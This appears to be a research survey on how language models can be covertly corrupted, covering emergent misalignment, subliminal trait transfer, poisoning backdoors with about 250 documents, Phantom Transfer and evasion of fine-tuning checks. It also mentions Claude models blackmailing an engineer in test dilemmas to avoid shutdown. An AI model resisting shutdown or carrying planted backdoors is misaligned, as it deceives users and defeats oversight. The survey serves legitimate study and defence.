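Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to insert security vulnerabilities into code without telling the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. In early 2025, they reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that the model had learned something broader than the coding task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how the model praised dictators and recommended crimes after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code.

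Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, being helpful and harmless) and, separately, for coherence. In Nadaf's description of the procedure, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish doesn't count. By this measure, 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on a set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

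Betley and colleagues repeated the experiment with other data sets, including secure code, to find out what caused the change. Only insecure code and "evil numbers", a set of number sequences, produced broad misalignment. Insecure code mostly lost its effect when the user asked for it as material for a security course. The code was nearly the same in that version, so the model must have responded to what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it.

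An experiment on base models, which have learned to predict text but not to act as assistants, supports this reading. Betley and colleagues labelled the two speakers in the training conversations either "User" and "Assistant" or "User_1" and "User_2". When the insecure code came from the "Assistant", the probability of a misaligned answer was 58.2%, compared with 2.6% for secure code. When it came from "User_2", the figures were 5.6% and 1.6%, so an attacker who looked only at the code would have badly misjudged the result.

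### How much of the effect is generalization

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe by overwriting its earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers posted to chemistry questions. Training on the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted ones. In *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 40.8% of Qwen3-14B's responses were unsafe before fine-tuning, compared with 45.4% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 47.9% after fine-tuning on secure code.

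Nadaf had similar trouble with the educational control. A model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after fine-tuning on the educational version. The original contrast between the two data sets may therefore depend on the size or type of model. At least in these smaller models, a rise in misaligned answers is weak evidence that the model has inferred anything about the assistant's intentions.

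The measurements are also fragile. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 data sets. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, and that the rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely an effect of answer length. When answer lengths were equalized, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

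### Whether the broad change is easier to learn

A model might learn the broad change because it is easier, just as a network learns a linear feature more easily than a banded one. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found this for emergent misalignment. By measures of efficiency and stability, the general solution was much easier to reach than one that confined the bad behaviour to the training subject.

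Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. They varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, hoping that some runs would settle on a different solution. No run fitted the data equally well while staying clearly better aligned on other subjects. This shows that the narrow solution is not easy to find by accident, but the search covered only one model and one data set, and changing the learning rate pushes a network only gently towards another solution.

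The broad change may be easy because the model already contains most of the structure involved. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model read identical answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. The differences in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects. The sets for different subjects overlapped about 650 times more than random sets would. This "persona" structure existed before any harmful fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such directions form early in a model's original training and still steer the finished model.

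Nadaf then blocked the persona directions throughout fine-tuning, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment does not show that a model prevented from learning the broad solution would learn the narrow one.

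Nadaf found that the model's loss curved about seven times more steeply along the persona directions than along random ones. This contradicts one possible explanation for why a broad change might come easily, which is that training could move the weights along the persona directions with almost no effect on the loss.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, attribute the breadth of emergent misalignment to superposition. On their account, the directions of features overlap, so strengthening one feature in training also strengthens its neighbours, some of which may be harmful. This explanation involves no personas and no inference by the model about who wrote the data.

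Nadaf's last experiment helps decide between these accounts. If broad misalignment comes from inference, bad advice on several subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount on one subject. If it is only a side effect, spreading the examples out should dilute it. Nadaf spread a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects and found that broad misalignment increased, by more than the sum of the separate changes would predict. This favours inference, although all of Nadaf's results come from one model.

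### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can pass from one model to another through training data that do not mention it, which is called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named owls more often than before fine-tuning. A person reading these data would not notice anything wrong with them, unlike the data used in emergent misalignment.

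Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the initial weights that the teacher and student share. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) summarizes the argument as an alignment between the gradient for learning the trait and the gradient for imitating the teacher. A short calculation shows why they align.

Let both models start from the same weights, and let the teacher acquire the trait by a small change Δ in its weights. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs, such as requests for numbers. The matrix J records how much each of these outputs changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, so a training step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by

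ηJᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher's change was a gradient step towards the trait, the student's step also increases the trait or leaves it unchanged. The unrelated inputs can be anything on which the two models' outputs differ.

In an invented example, a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its preference for owls is a, and it outputs the number a + b. Raising a to 1 gives the teacher its trait, so it outputs 1 while the student still outputs 0. Training the student to output 1 raises both weights equally, to 0.5, which gives it half the teacher's preference for owls. A student that outputs b − a would also learn to output 1, but by raising b to 0.5 and lowering a to −0.5, which would give it an aversion to owls. In a real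 network, the starting weights determine how the trait and the output are connected, so the argument fails for a student that started with different weights.

The calculation covers one small step and doesn't give the size of the effect. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed small image networks through full training. The student imitated only teacher outputs unrelated to naming digits, but it still learned to recognize 55% of handwritten digits on average. The two gradients pointed partly in the same direction on 78% of steps. The average cosine between them was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, so the effect comes from a very weak pull repeated over many steps.

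In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the number lists contain meaningful hints. For example, a model that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should disrupt meaningful associations, but it made the transfer 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times in another. The signal therefore seems to depend on accidental connections that the two copies share, so a person inspecting the lists would have no way to recognize it.

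### How reliable subliminal learning is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a common shortcut in fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's weights W₀ frozen and trains a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the size of the addition, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the addition can have. The transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, with a liking for cats peaking at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the transfer disappeared.

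The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's message. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, and 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. The model's usual rate was 8.9%. An attacker who relied on this channel would have to know or guess both the developer's rank and the system prompt.

*Subliminal Steering* (2026) disputes part of this. It reports that a trait passes to the student even when the student trains all its weights. In its experiments, the teacher gets the trait from a fixed direction added to its internal activity instead of from an instruction. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that even a trait given by instruction passes largely through a single such direction. Removing that direction from the teacher while it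 wrote the data eliminated nearly all of the transfer. The disagreement suggests that the strength of the signal matters more than LoRA itself.

A single direction may be enough for a liking for owls, but harmful traits are often more complicated. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) therefore tested traits with more structure in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then had it write number sequences. A student trained on these sequences answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. The backdoor also worked for 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had never seen in training. A developer could search these sequences for female names or French text and find neither.

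They tested three other traits:

| Trait | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a text (accuracy) | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Predicting the outputs of a small random network (share of variance explained) | almost no valid answers | 38% | 92% |
| Cheating in a chess environment (share of games) | 10.9% | 58.3% | 100% |

The random network is the most surprising case because the student could not have seen the task before. A linear formula explains 27% of the variance, so the student had learned some of the network's more complex behaviour from word lists and answers to everyday requests.

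Most of these results required more than text. For the backdoor in French, the random network and the chess environment, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time). When trained on ordinary text instead, the student explained none of the variance in the random network's outputs. An attacker who posts text online does not supply these probabilities. The letter-counting experiment is closer to such an attack because the student learned only from the teacher's written answers. All students fell short of their teachers. They also shared a base model with their teachers, as in the work of Cloud and colleagues, who found no transfer between different base models.

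### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

An attacker who posts text on the public web controls only a tiny share of a large model's training data. If an attack's success depended on that share, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger.

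The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the share of poisoned text, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, after they had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

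In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, using a trigger that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mostly determined whether the attack succeeded. The model needed more poisoned examples when many fell into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that it has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, and each batch provides only one step. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

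Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Here too, adding more clean data made little difference to the attack's success. The model still refused when the trigger was absent.

Some earlier experiments suggest that larger models are easier to poison, and these experiments don't show that they are harder. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each, at most 100 of them harmful. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, but the Gemma-2 series showed the opposite trend.

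### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the percentage of poisoned examples matters, so a constant count is not a general law of poisoning. The researchers instructed a teacher model to feel warmly about a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, while it answered ordinary requests briefly. They then removed every answer that referred to the target or showed a detectable liking for it. Student models trained on the remaining answers became concise, which was the data set's apparent purpose, but also began to name the target as their favourite.

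Unlike the traits in the original subliminal experiments, this one passed between unrelated models. In a test with three additional students and two targets, the success rate ranged from 6% to 96%, and it was zero for students trained on clean data:

| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

No student was the most susceptible to both targets, so an attacker who had tried only one target would have ranked the students wrongly for the other.

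A data set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers had as much effect as one with twice as many of each. Both were 40% poisoned, and most of the other experiments used entirely poisoned data. An attacker would therefore have to supply a large part of a developer's fine-tuning data, which is much more demanding than putting 250 documents on the web.

The difference probably comes from the trigger. Clean text hardly ever contains a rare trigger string, so training on it does little to remove the model's response to that string. But a general warmth towards a target affects the style of ordinary answers, so every clean answer in the training data counteracts it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. One test would be to vary count and percentage separately for the version of Phantom Transfer that Draganov and colleagues activated with a password.

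Filtering the data did not remove the effect, even when the defender knew how the attack worked. Jürß and Liò suggest that this is because the trace can be detected only in the data set as a whole, not in any single answer. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the numbers for clean answers to the same requests, and averaged the differences. Then they found the 20 topics closest to the average. When they had a clean version of the teacher for comparison, the 20 included a topic related to the hidden target for 97% of the data sets, and one related to a given wrong target for 7%. Without access to the teacher, the figures were 57% and 11%.

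A developer can use this method to detect that a data set leans towards religion, for instance, but not always to identify which one. The method can't distinguish liking from dislike. All the data sets were fully poisoned, and clean answers would dilute the average just as they dilute the attack.

### How far an attacker can predict the result

For all these attacks, the attacker needs some idea of how a model will generalize. Wang and colleagues tried to predict this without fine-tuning. They ran the candidate data through the original model, averaged its internal activity, and added that average to the model's activity while it answered test questions. The data came from subliminal experiments and never mentioned the target. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite.

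| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast was close for two targets, far too low for the third and in the wrong direction for the fourth. Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result, which they could identify only because they knew the outcome. Still, searching the data for keywords or asking another model to judge the data gave no warning.

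Forecasts are better when the question is narrower. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) taught models new relations built on ones they already knew. The more easily a linear readout could extract the old relation from a model's internal activity, the better the new one generalized. In three runs on one model, the correlation was between 0.92 and 0.93. For emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues used the original model's internal activity as it read each question, before it answered, to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions.

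Nadaf's forecast used only the first step of fine-tuning. That step's effect on each test question correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the change after up to 375 steps. But the forecast mostly identified questions on which the model's answers are easy to shift, whatever the training data. The first step on harmless chat data moved the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did. So an attacker could use such a forecast to guess which answers will change, but not to choose data that will make the model misbehave.

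Developers have the same difficulty when they try to improve a model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation, but misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training data also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more such data reduced it to about 1%.

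However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The models had learned the narrow rule instead of the broad one their developers wanted. A much smaller data set generalized better. In it, the assistant gives careful advice to a user who faces an ethical dilemma, but never faces one itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well on the original test as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and better in an audit of other behaviour.

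Training on six thousand examples of bad code changed a model's answers about dictators, but training on ten thousand examples of resisting temptation barely changed how a model behaved when tempted. No theory predicted both results. In both the insecure-code experiments and Anthropic's, data that reveal something about the assistant's character seem to have broader effects than data that only show the right action. This is a useful rule of thumb for an attacker, but it doesn't predict how broad the effect will be. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment among the reasons Anthropic needs to study its models' internal workings.

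An attacker may not need to predict how a model will generalize from a data set, because anyone with an open model can fine-tune a copy, see what happens and discard the data sets that fail. The attacker still doesn't know whether the target will generalize as the copy did, and the results for the three student models in Phantom Transfer show how much that can vary.

### From experiments to deployed systems

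In all the experiments above, the researchers trained or fine-tuned the affected models themselves, so none shows an outsider corrupting a model that was already in public use. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work concluding that attackers could realistically alter web text that developers later collect, but note that attacks through fine-tuning data are less well studied.

Bowen and colleagues came closest to a commercial setting by using OpenAI's fine-tuning service on models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the highest possible score for political bias when at most 2% of their fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Most of the models did not learn a backdoor that depended on the year, although GPT-4o mini partly did. OpenAI's automatic checks disabled GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after they were fine-tuned on openly harmful answers, but Bowen and colleagues got past the checks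 by slightly changing the data.

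## Whether secrecy about a model makes it harder to exploit

An attacker with a copy of the target can test an attack before using it. If the developer keeps the model secret, the attacker has to work with a stand-in, and the attack may fail. For example, Hayase and Oh's backdoor images mostly failed when they were designed using the kernel of an untrained network. An attacker without a copy also has to collect data, train surrogate models or send the target test inputs, which the developer can count and limit. Secrecy therefore makes an attack harder, but that doesn't make it safe to rely on secrecy.

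### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long distrusted secret designs. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Kerckhoffs's principle limits secrecy to something small that its owner can quickly replace. Many people have to know a cipher's design, so it will probably leak, and replacing it can take years.

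In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) object to secret classifiers because information about a classifier may leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. They concede that secrecy may be necessary for good classification in some cases.

Decisions can reveal a simple rule quickly. Suppose a firm accepts everyone above a secret cutoff between 0 and 4, and someone can apply repeatedly with any score they like. They try 2 first, then 1 or 3 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. After nine tries they know the cutoff to within 0.01. A network has thousands of inputs, so an attacker needs many more tries, but every answer still reveals something about the model.

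### Strategic classification

The most developed theory of secrecy comes from strategic classification, the study of classifiers applied to people who can change the inputs. It concerns loan applicants and students rather than hackers. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that selects students by the number of books in their parents' home, which predicts success at school. Parents who know the criterion can buy an attic full of unread books, which turns the number of books into a shortcut.

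Hardt and colleagues describe the situation as a game. The firm publishes a classifier f that outputs +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A person with features x may change them to u at a cost c(x, u), and picks the u that maximizes

f(u) − c(x, u)

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so people make any change that gets them accepted and costs less than 2. The firm wants to judge everyone by their original features. Since it can predict how people will respond, it can make the rule stricter to compensate.

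Rules designed in this way can work without secrecy. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues found that their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) report a large field experiment in Kenya in which rules designed to remain stable under manipulation, even when everyone knows them, outperformed standard ones.

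### The price of opacity

A cautious firm might build a rule that withstands gaming and also keep it secret. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, showed that this can be worse than publishing the same rule. In their model, applicants see how the firm decided on some other people, infer a rule f̂ from those decisions, and adapt to f̂ instead of the true rule f. The firm's error is

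err(f, f̂) = P[h(x) ≠ f(Δ(x))]

where h(x) is the correct decision for a person with features x, and Δ(x) is what those features become after the person adapts to f̂. The price of opacity is the extra error that comes from hiding the rule:

POP = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Secrecy can add many errors even when applicants guess the rule almost perfectly. Applicants who adapt change only enough to cross the boundary they believe in, so they gather in the narrow region where the true and guessed rules disagree, even if few of them started there. Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people who receive a different final decision because of the secrecy.

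Their main theorem gives a condition under which the price must be positive:

P(E) > 2·err(f*, f*) + 2ε

Here f* is the best rule the firm could publish, and ε is how much worse the firm's own rule would do if published. The firm would accept everyone in E under a public rule but rejects them under a secret one. Rejecting the qualified members of E is a mistake and rejecting the unqualified ones is a correction, so the price equals P(E) minus twice the share of the population that is both in E and unqualified. That share can't exceed err(f, f), because the firm would wrongly accept all of these people if it published its rule. Since err(f, f) = err(f*, f*) + ε, the condition follows.

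The proof also shows that keeping a given rule secret never lets in additional cheats, because anyone who gets accepted while guessing at the rule could also have been accepted while knowing it.

### A worked example

Suppose the scores of a firm's applicants follow a standard normal distribution, and applicants who score above 0 are qualified. Anyone can raise their score by up to 2. If the firm publishes a cutoff of 2, every qualified applicant can reach it and no unqualified applicant can, so the firm makes no errors.

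Now suppose the firm hides its cutoff of 2 and applicants believe it is 1.9. The two cutoffs give different results only for people with scores between 1.9 and 2, who make up 0.6% of applicants. But everyone between 0 and 1.9 raises their score to exactly 1.9, and those between 1.9 and 2 don't change theirs because they think they already pass. The firm rejects both groups, which together make up about 48% of all applicants, even though everyone in them is qualified.

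If applicants believe the cutoff is 2.1, the damage is much smaller. Qualified applicants between 0 and 0.1 think they can't reach it and give up, which causes an error of about 4%. The other qualified applicants aim for 2.1 or are already above it, so they pass.

The table adds a careless firm that ignores gaming and sets its cutoff at 0. All figures are shares of all applicants.

| True cutoff | Believed cutoff | Qualified but rejected | Unqualified but accepted |
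|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (public) | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 48% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 4% | 0% |
| 0 | 0 (public) | 0% | 48% |
| 0 | −0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0% | 47% |

The last two columns measure different things. Where the price of opacity is 48 percentage points, no cheat got in, and the whole price is harm to honest people. An attack success rate would count only the last column, and by that measure secrecy did no harm to the careful firm and sometimes helped the careless one. For the careless firm the price can be negative, and Ghalme and colleagues also found negative prices in one of their simulations. But secrecy protected the careless firm only when applicants guessed too low. When they guessed slightly too high, almost as many cheats got in as under a public rule.

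The 48% also depends on applicants aiming exactly at the cutoff they believe in. If everyone who adapts goes as much as 0.2 past it to be safe, the error at a believed cutoff of 1.9 falls to 0.6%. In Ghalme and colleagues' test on loan data, such a safety margin nearly closed the gap only when applicants used a tenth of their total budget on it and had seen about 1,000 decisions.

### Applicants who learn from their friends

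The loan data came from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. Ghalme and colleagues took 20,222 loan requests and six features that a borrower could change, such as the amount requested and the use of credit cards. They used Hardt and colleagues' method to build the firm's rule and simulated how borrowers would adapt.

When borrowers knew the rule, the rule was about as accurate (84%) as an ordinary classifier is on people who don't adapt. Accuracy was about nine percentage points lower when each borrower had to infer the rule from the firm's decisions about a few other people, and still about four points lower when they had seen 4,096 decisions. When borrowers had seen only a few decisions, secrecy led the firm to reject roughly half of the qualified ones. "Qualified" means that Prosper's secret credit grade was B or better, so the experiment did not test who would repay.

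The website also had a social network, which the researchers used to simulate what each borrower could learn from friends and friends of friends. One borrower would have received a loan with her original application, but nearly all her contacts had been turned down, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and got rejected. Secrecy therefore most harms people who know few successful applicants.

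Past rules can mislead people too. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied applicants who know only earlier rules, such as last year's admission cutoffs. The applicants respond to a weighted average of those rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the next one. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of different starting profiles that people can disguise as the same profile. These results assume that applicants arrive in the order that causes the most mistakes, so hiding the rule would probably cause fewer extra mistakes at an ordinary university.

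### Releasing part of the rule

A firm can also partly reveal its rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), the firm announces a set of possible rules that must include the true one. Acceptance is worth 1 in this model, so nobody raises their score by more than 1.

In one of their examples, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and people above 1.9 are qualified. The best cutoff to publish is 2. Everyone above 1 can reach it, so the firm wrongly accepts the 45% of people between 1 and 1.9, and its accuracy is 55%. Suppose instead that the cutoff is still 2, but applicants think there is a 90% chance it is 1.8 and a 10% chance it is 2. For someone below 1.8, aiming for 2 instead of 1.8 takes an extra 0.2 of effort and raises the chance of acceptance by only 0.1. Unqualified people therefore stop at 1.8 or stay where they are, and the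 firm rejects them. People above 1.9 need less than 0.1 of effort to reach 2, so they do, and the firm accepts them. Accuracy rises to 100%.

Announcing that the cutoff is either 1.8 or 2 produces this result, but so does saying nothing, because applicants already believed it. Cohen and colleagues give another example, in which a partial announcement works better than either revealing the exact cutoff or saying nothing. Half the applicants are unqualified and score 0, and the other half are qualified and score 0.4. The true cutoff is 0.5, and applicants assign probabilities of 20%, 10% and 70% to cutoffs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7.

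- If the firm publishes the cutoff, both groups move to 0.5 and pass.
- If it says nothing, both groups move to 0.7 and pass.
- If it rules out only 0.7, applicants think 0.1 is twice as likely as 0.5. The unqualified ones settle for 0.1 and fail, while the qualified ones take the short step to 0.5 and pass.

Accuracy is 50% in the first two cases and 100% in the third.

The method works only if all applicants hold the same beliefs and the firm knows what they are. Finding the best announcement is also computationally intractable for arbitrary beliefs, though Cohen and colleagues can find it efficiently when applicants consider every cutoff on a list equally likely. In the example with 1.8 and 2, applicants must also remain confident in the wrong cutoff, which seems unlikely once they hear that everyone who stopped at 1.8 failed.

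This also requires applicants to be willing to gamble. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes instead that people are cautious and change their features only if doing so guarantees acceptance under every rule in the announced set. In the example with 1.8 and 2, cautious applicants would all aim for 2, and accuracy would fall back to 55%.

Caution can also help a firm. Hikri and Rosenfeld describe an employer who announces that the interview will cover either problem solving or algorithms, but not both. Candidates then have to prepare for both, which takes the least effort for those already good at both. They find that, in general, neither full disclosure nor full secrecy gives the best accuracy. But for a given true rule, adding possible rules to the announcement never reduces the effort qualified people need to be sure of acceptance, and often increases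 it.

Cohen and colleagues proved that, for rules that consist of a single cutoff, publishing the cutoff keeps wrongful rejections as low as possible. Keeping it secret never admits more unqualified people than publishing it does. A firm that worries more about admitting unqualified applicants than about rejecting qualified ones therefore has a reason to keep the cutoff secret.

### From applicants to attackers

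Most users of an image classifier submit their photographs as they are, so they don't need to guess the rule. Secrecy therefore rarely causes the main problem it causes in the loan example, which is harm to honest people who guess wrong. But applicants in the loan example get one attempt, whereas someone attacking a classifier can often try thousands of inputs.

Disclosure also helps an attacker on a network more than it helps most applicants. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that organizations use the fear of gaming too freely as an excuse for secrecy. In their view, disclosure can seriously increase gaming only under four conditions:

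- The classifier relies on imperfect stand-ins for what it is meant to measure.
- The disclosed information concerns characteristics that people can change.
- Changing them costs less than it gains.
- The change improves the score without improving the person's true eligibility.

Many automated decisions about people don't meet all of these conditions. Some depend on age, for example, which nobody can change. An adversarial example meets all four, because the network relies on fragile features and the attacker can alter pixels with almost no effort without changing what the picture shows. Cofone and Strandburg add that with a complicated model, people often can't tell which combination of changes would help. An attacker who has the weights can compute that combination.

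One proposal is to disclose the sensitive parts of a system only to an auditor. This would suit networks, because secrecy can hide a developer's mistakes as well as protect against attackers.

### Hidden gradients

Some defenses keep an attacker from using a network's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output, but these defenses can be weaker than they look. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when its one input is above 0.5, and the defender rounds the input to one decimal place before classifying it. At an input of 0.32, a tiny change has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows the gradient leaves the input unchanged. But changing the input to 0.58 still changes the answer. An attacker can find such a change by trying a few inputs, or by training a surrogate without the rounding and using its gradient.

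In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defenses and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, using adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defense they target.

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine other defenses against attackers who did not have the weights. Their adaptive attacker takes some of the training images, queries the target model for labels, and trains a surrogate model on them. Because the surrogate imitates the defended network, adversarial examples made for the surrogate are more likely to fool that network too. They gave attackers between 1% and 100% of the training data. Seven of the nine defenses improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

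Mahmood and colleagues point out that neural networks can violate an assumption cryptographers normally make, that a system that withstands an attacker who knows everything will also withstand one who knows less. A defense that hides its gradients may stop an attack that uses the weights but fail against one that doesn't. In that case the test with the weights was too weak, since an attacker who has the weights can ignore them and use the other attack.

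These results are weaker evidence against secrecy than they may seem. Mahmood and colleagues kept the weights secret for both defended and undefended networks, so their finding that most defenses added little protection does not show that secrecy itself is useless. Their adaptive attacker also needed at least some training images and permission to query the target, both of which a developer can restrict.

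In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks had broken 12 recent defenses meant to protect language models against harmful requests and planted instructions, most of them more than 90% of the time. In the original tests of most of these defenses, attacks had succeeded close to 0% of the time. Some of the adaptive attacks used random search or reinforcement learning, which need only the model's responses, not its gradients.

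### What a developer can hide

A developer who runs a model on their own servers can hide its weights, which prevents an attacker from computing exact gradients. The attacker can recover some of this information by querying the model, but queries take time and may attract attention.

Developers can also hide the training recipe. This helps most against attacks that depend on the recipe's details, such as subliminal learning, or on features that a network relies on only when trained with certain optimizers.

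A developer can't hide the biases that nearly all networks trained by gradient descent share. Attacks that exploit these biases, such as poisoned training data made with a linear surrogate model or input changes computed from labelled data, can work without access to the target's weights.

Retraining a network also protects it much less than changing the key protects a cipher. A new key makes the enemy's knowledge of the old one useless, but a network retrained from new random weights on the same data will often rely on the same easy features, so an attack built for the old network may still work. To make the attacker's knowledge obsolete, the developer has to change what the network learns. Finer labels did this in experiments by Li and colleagues, and a different activation function did it in experiments by Min and Vidal. Both groups measured the improvement in robustness with attacks that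 use the weights, so neither improvement depends on keeping the model secret.

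## Whether differences among models make them harder to exploit

Models that rely on different features might be safer than models that all rely on the same ones, since an attack built for one could fail on the others. Researchers have proposed two ways to use these differences. A developer can run several models on each input and combine their answers, which could protect every decision because an attacker would have to fool enough of the models at once. Alternatively, different organizations can rely on different models, which only limits how many users one attack can harm.

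### Ensembles that share a shortcut

An ensemble is a group of models whose answers a developer combines. Its members are usually networks trained separately on the same data, and the ensemble is often more accurate than any one of them. Shah and colleagues' ensembles still had simplicity bias, because each network's answer depended only on the linear coordinate, so the average of their answers did too.

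Their tests of single networks suggest that varying the training recipe would not have helped. They paired four activation functions with three optimizers, including SGD and Adam. They also tried dropout (switching off random units during training), different penalties on large weights, and starting weights up to ten times smaller or larger. Every time, shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the network to guessing. They also took a network that already classified perfectly using only banded coordinates and trained it further on data that included the linear coordinate. Afterward, it relied partly on that coordinate. When they started training halfway between this network's weights and random ones, the trained network relied on the linear coordinate alone.

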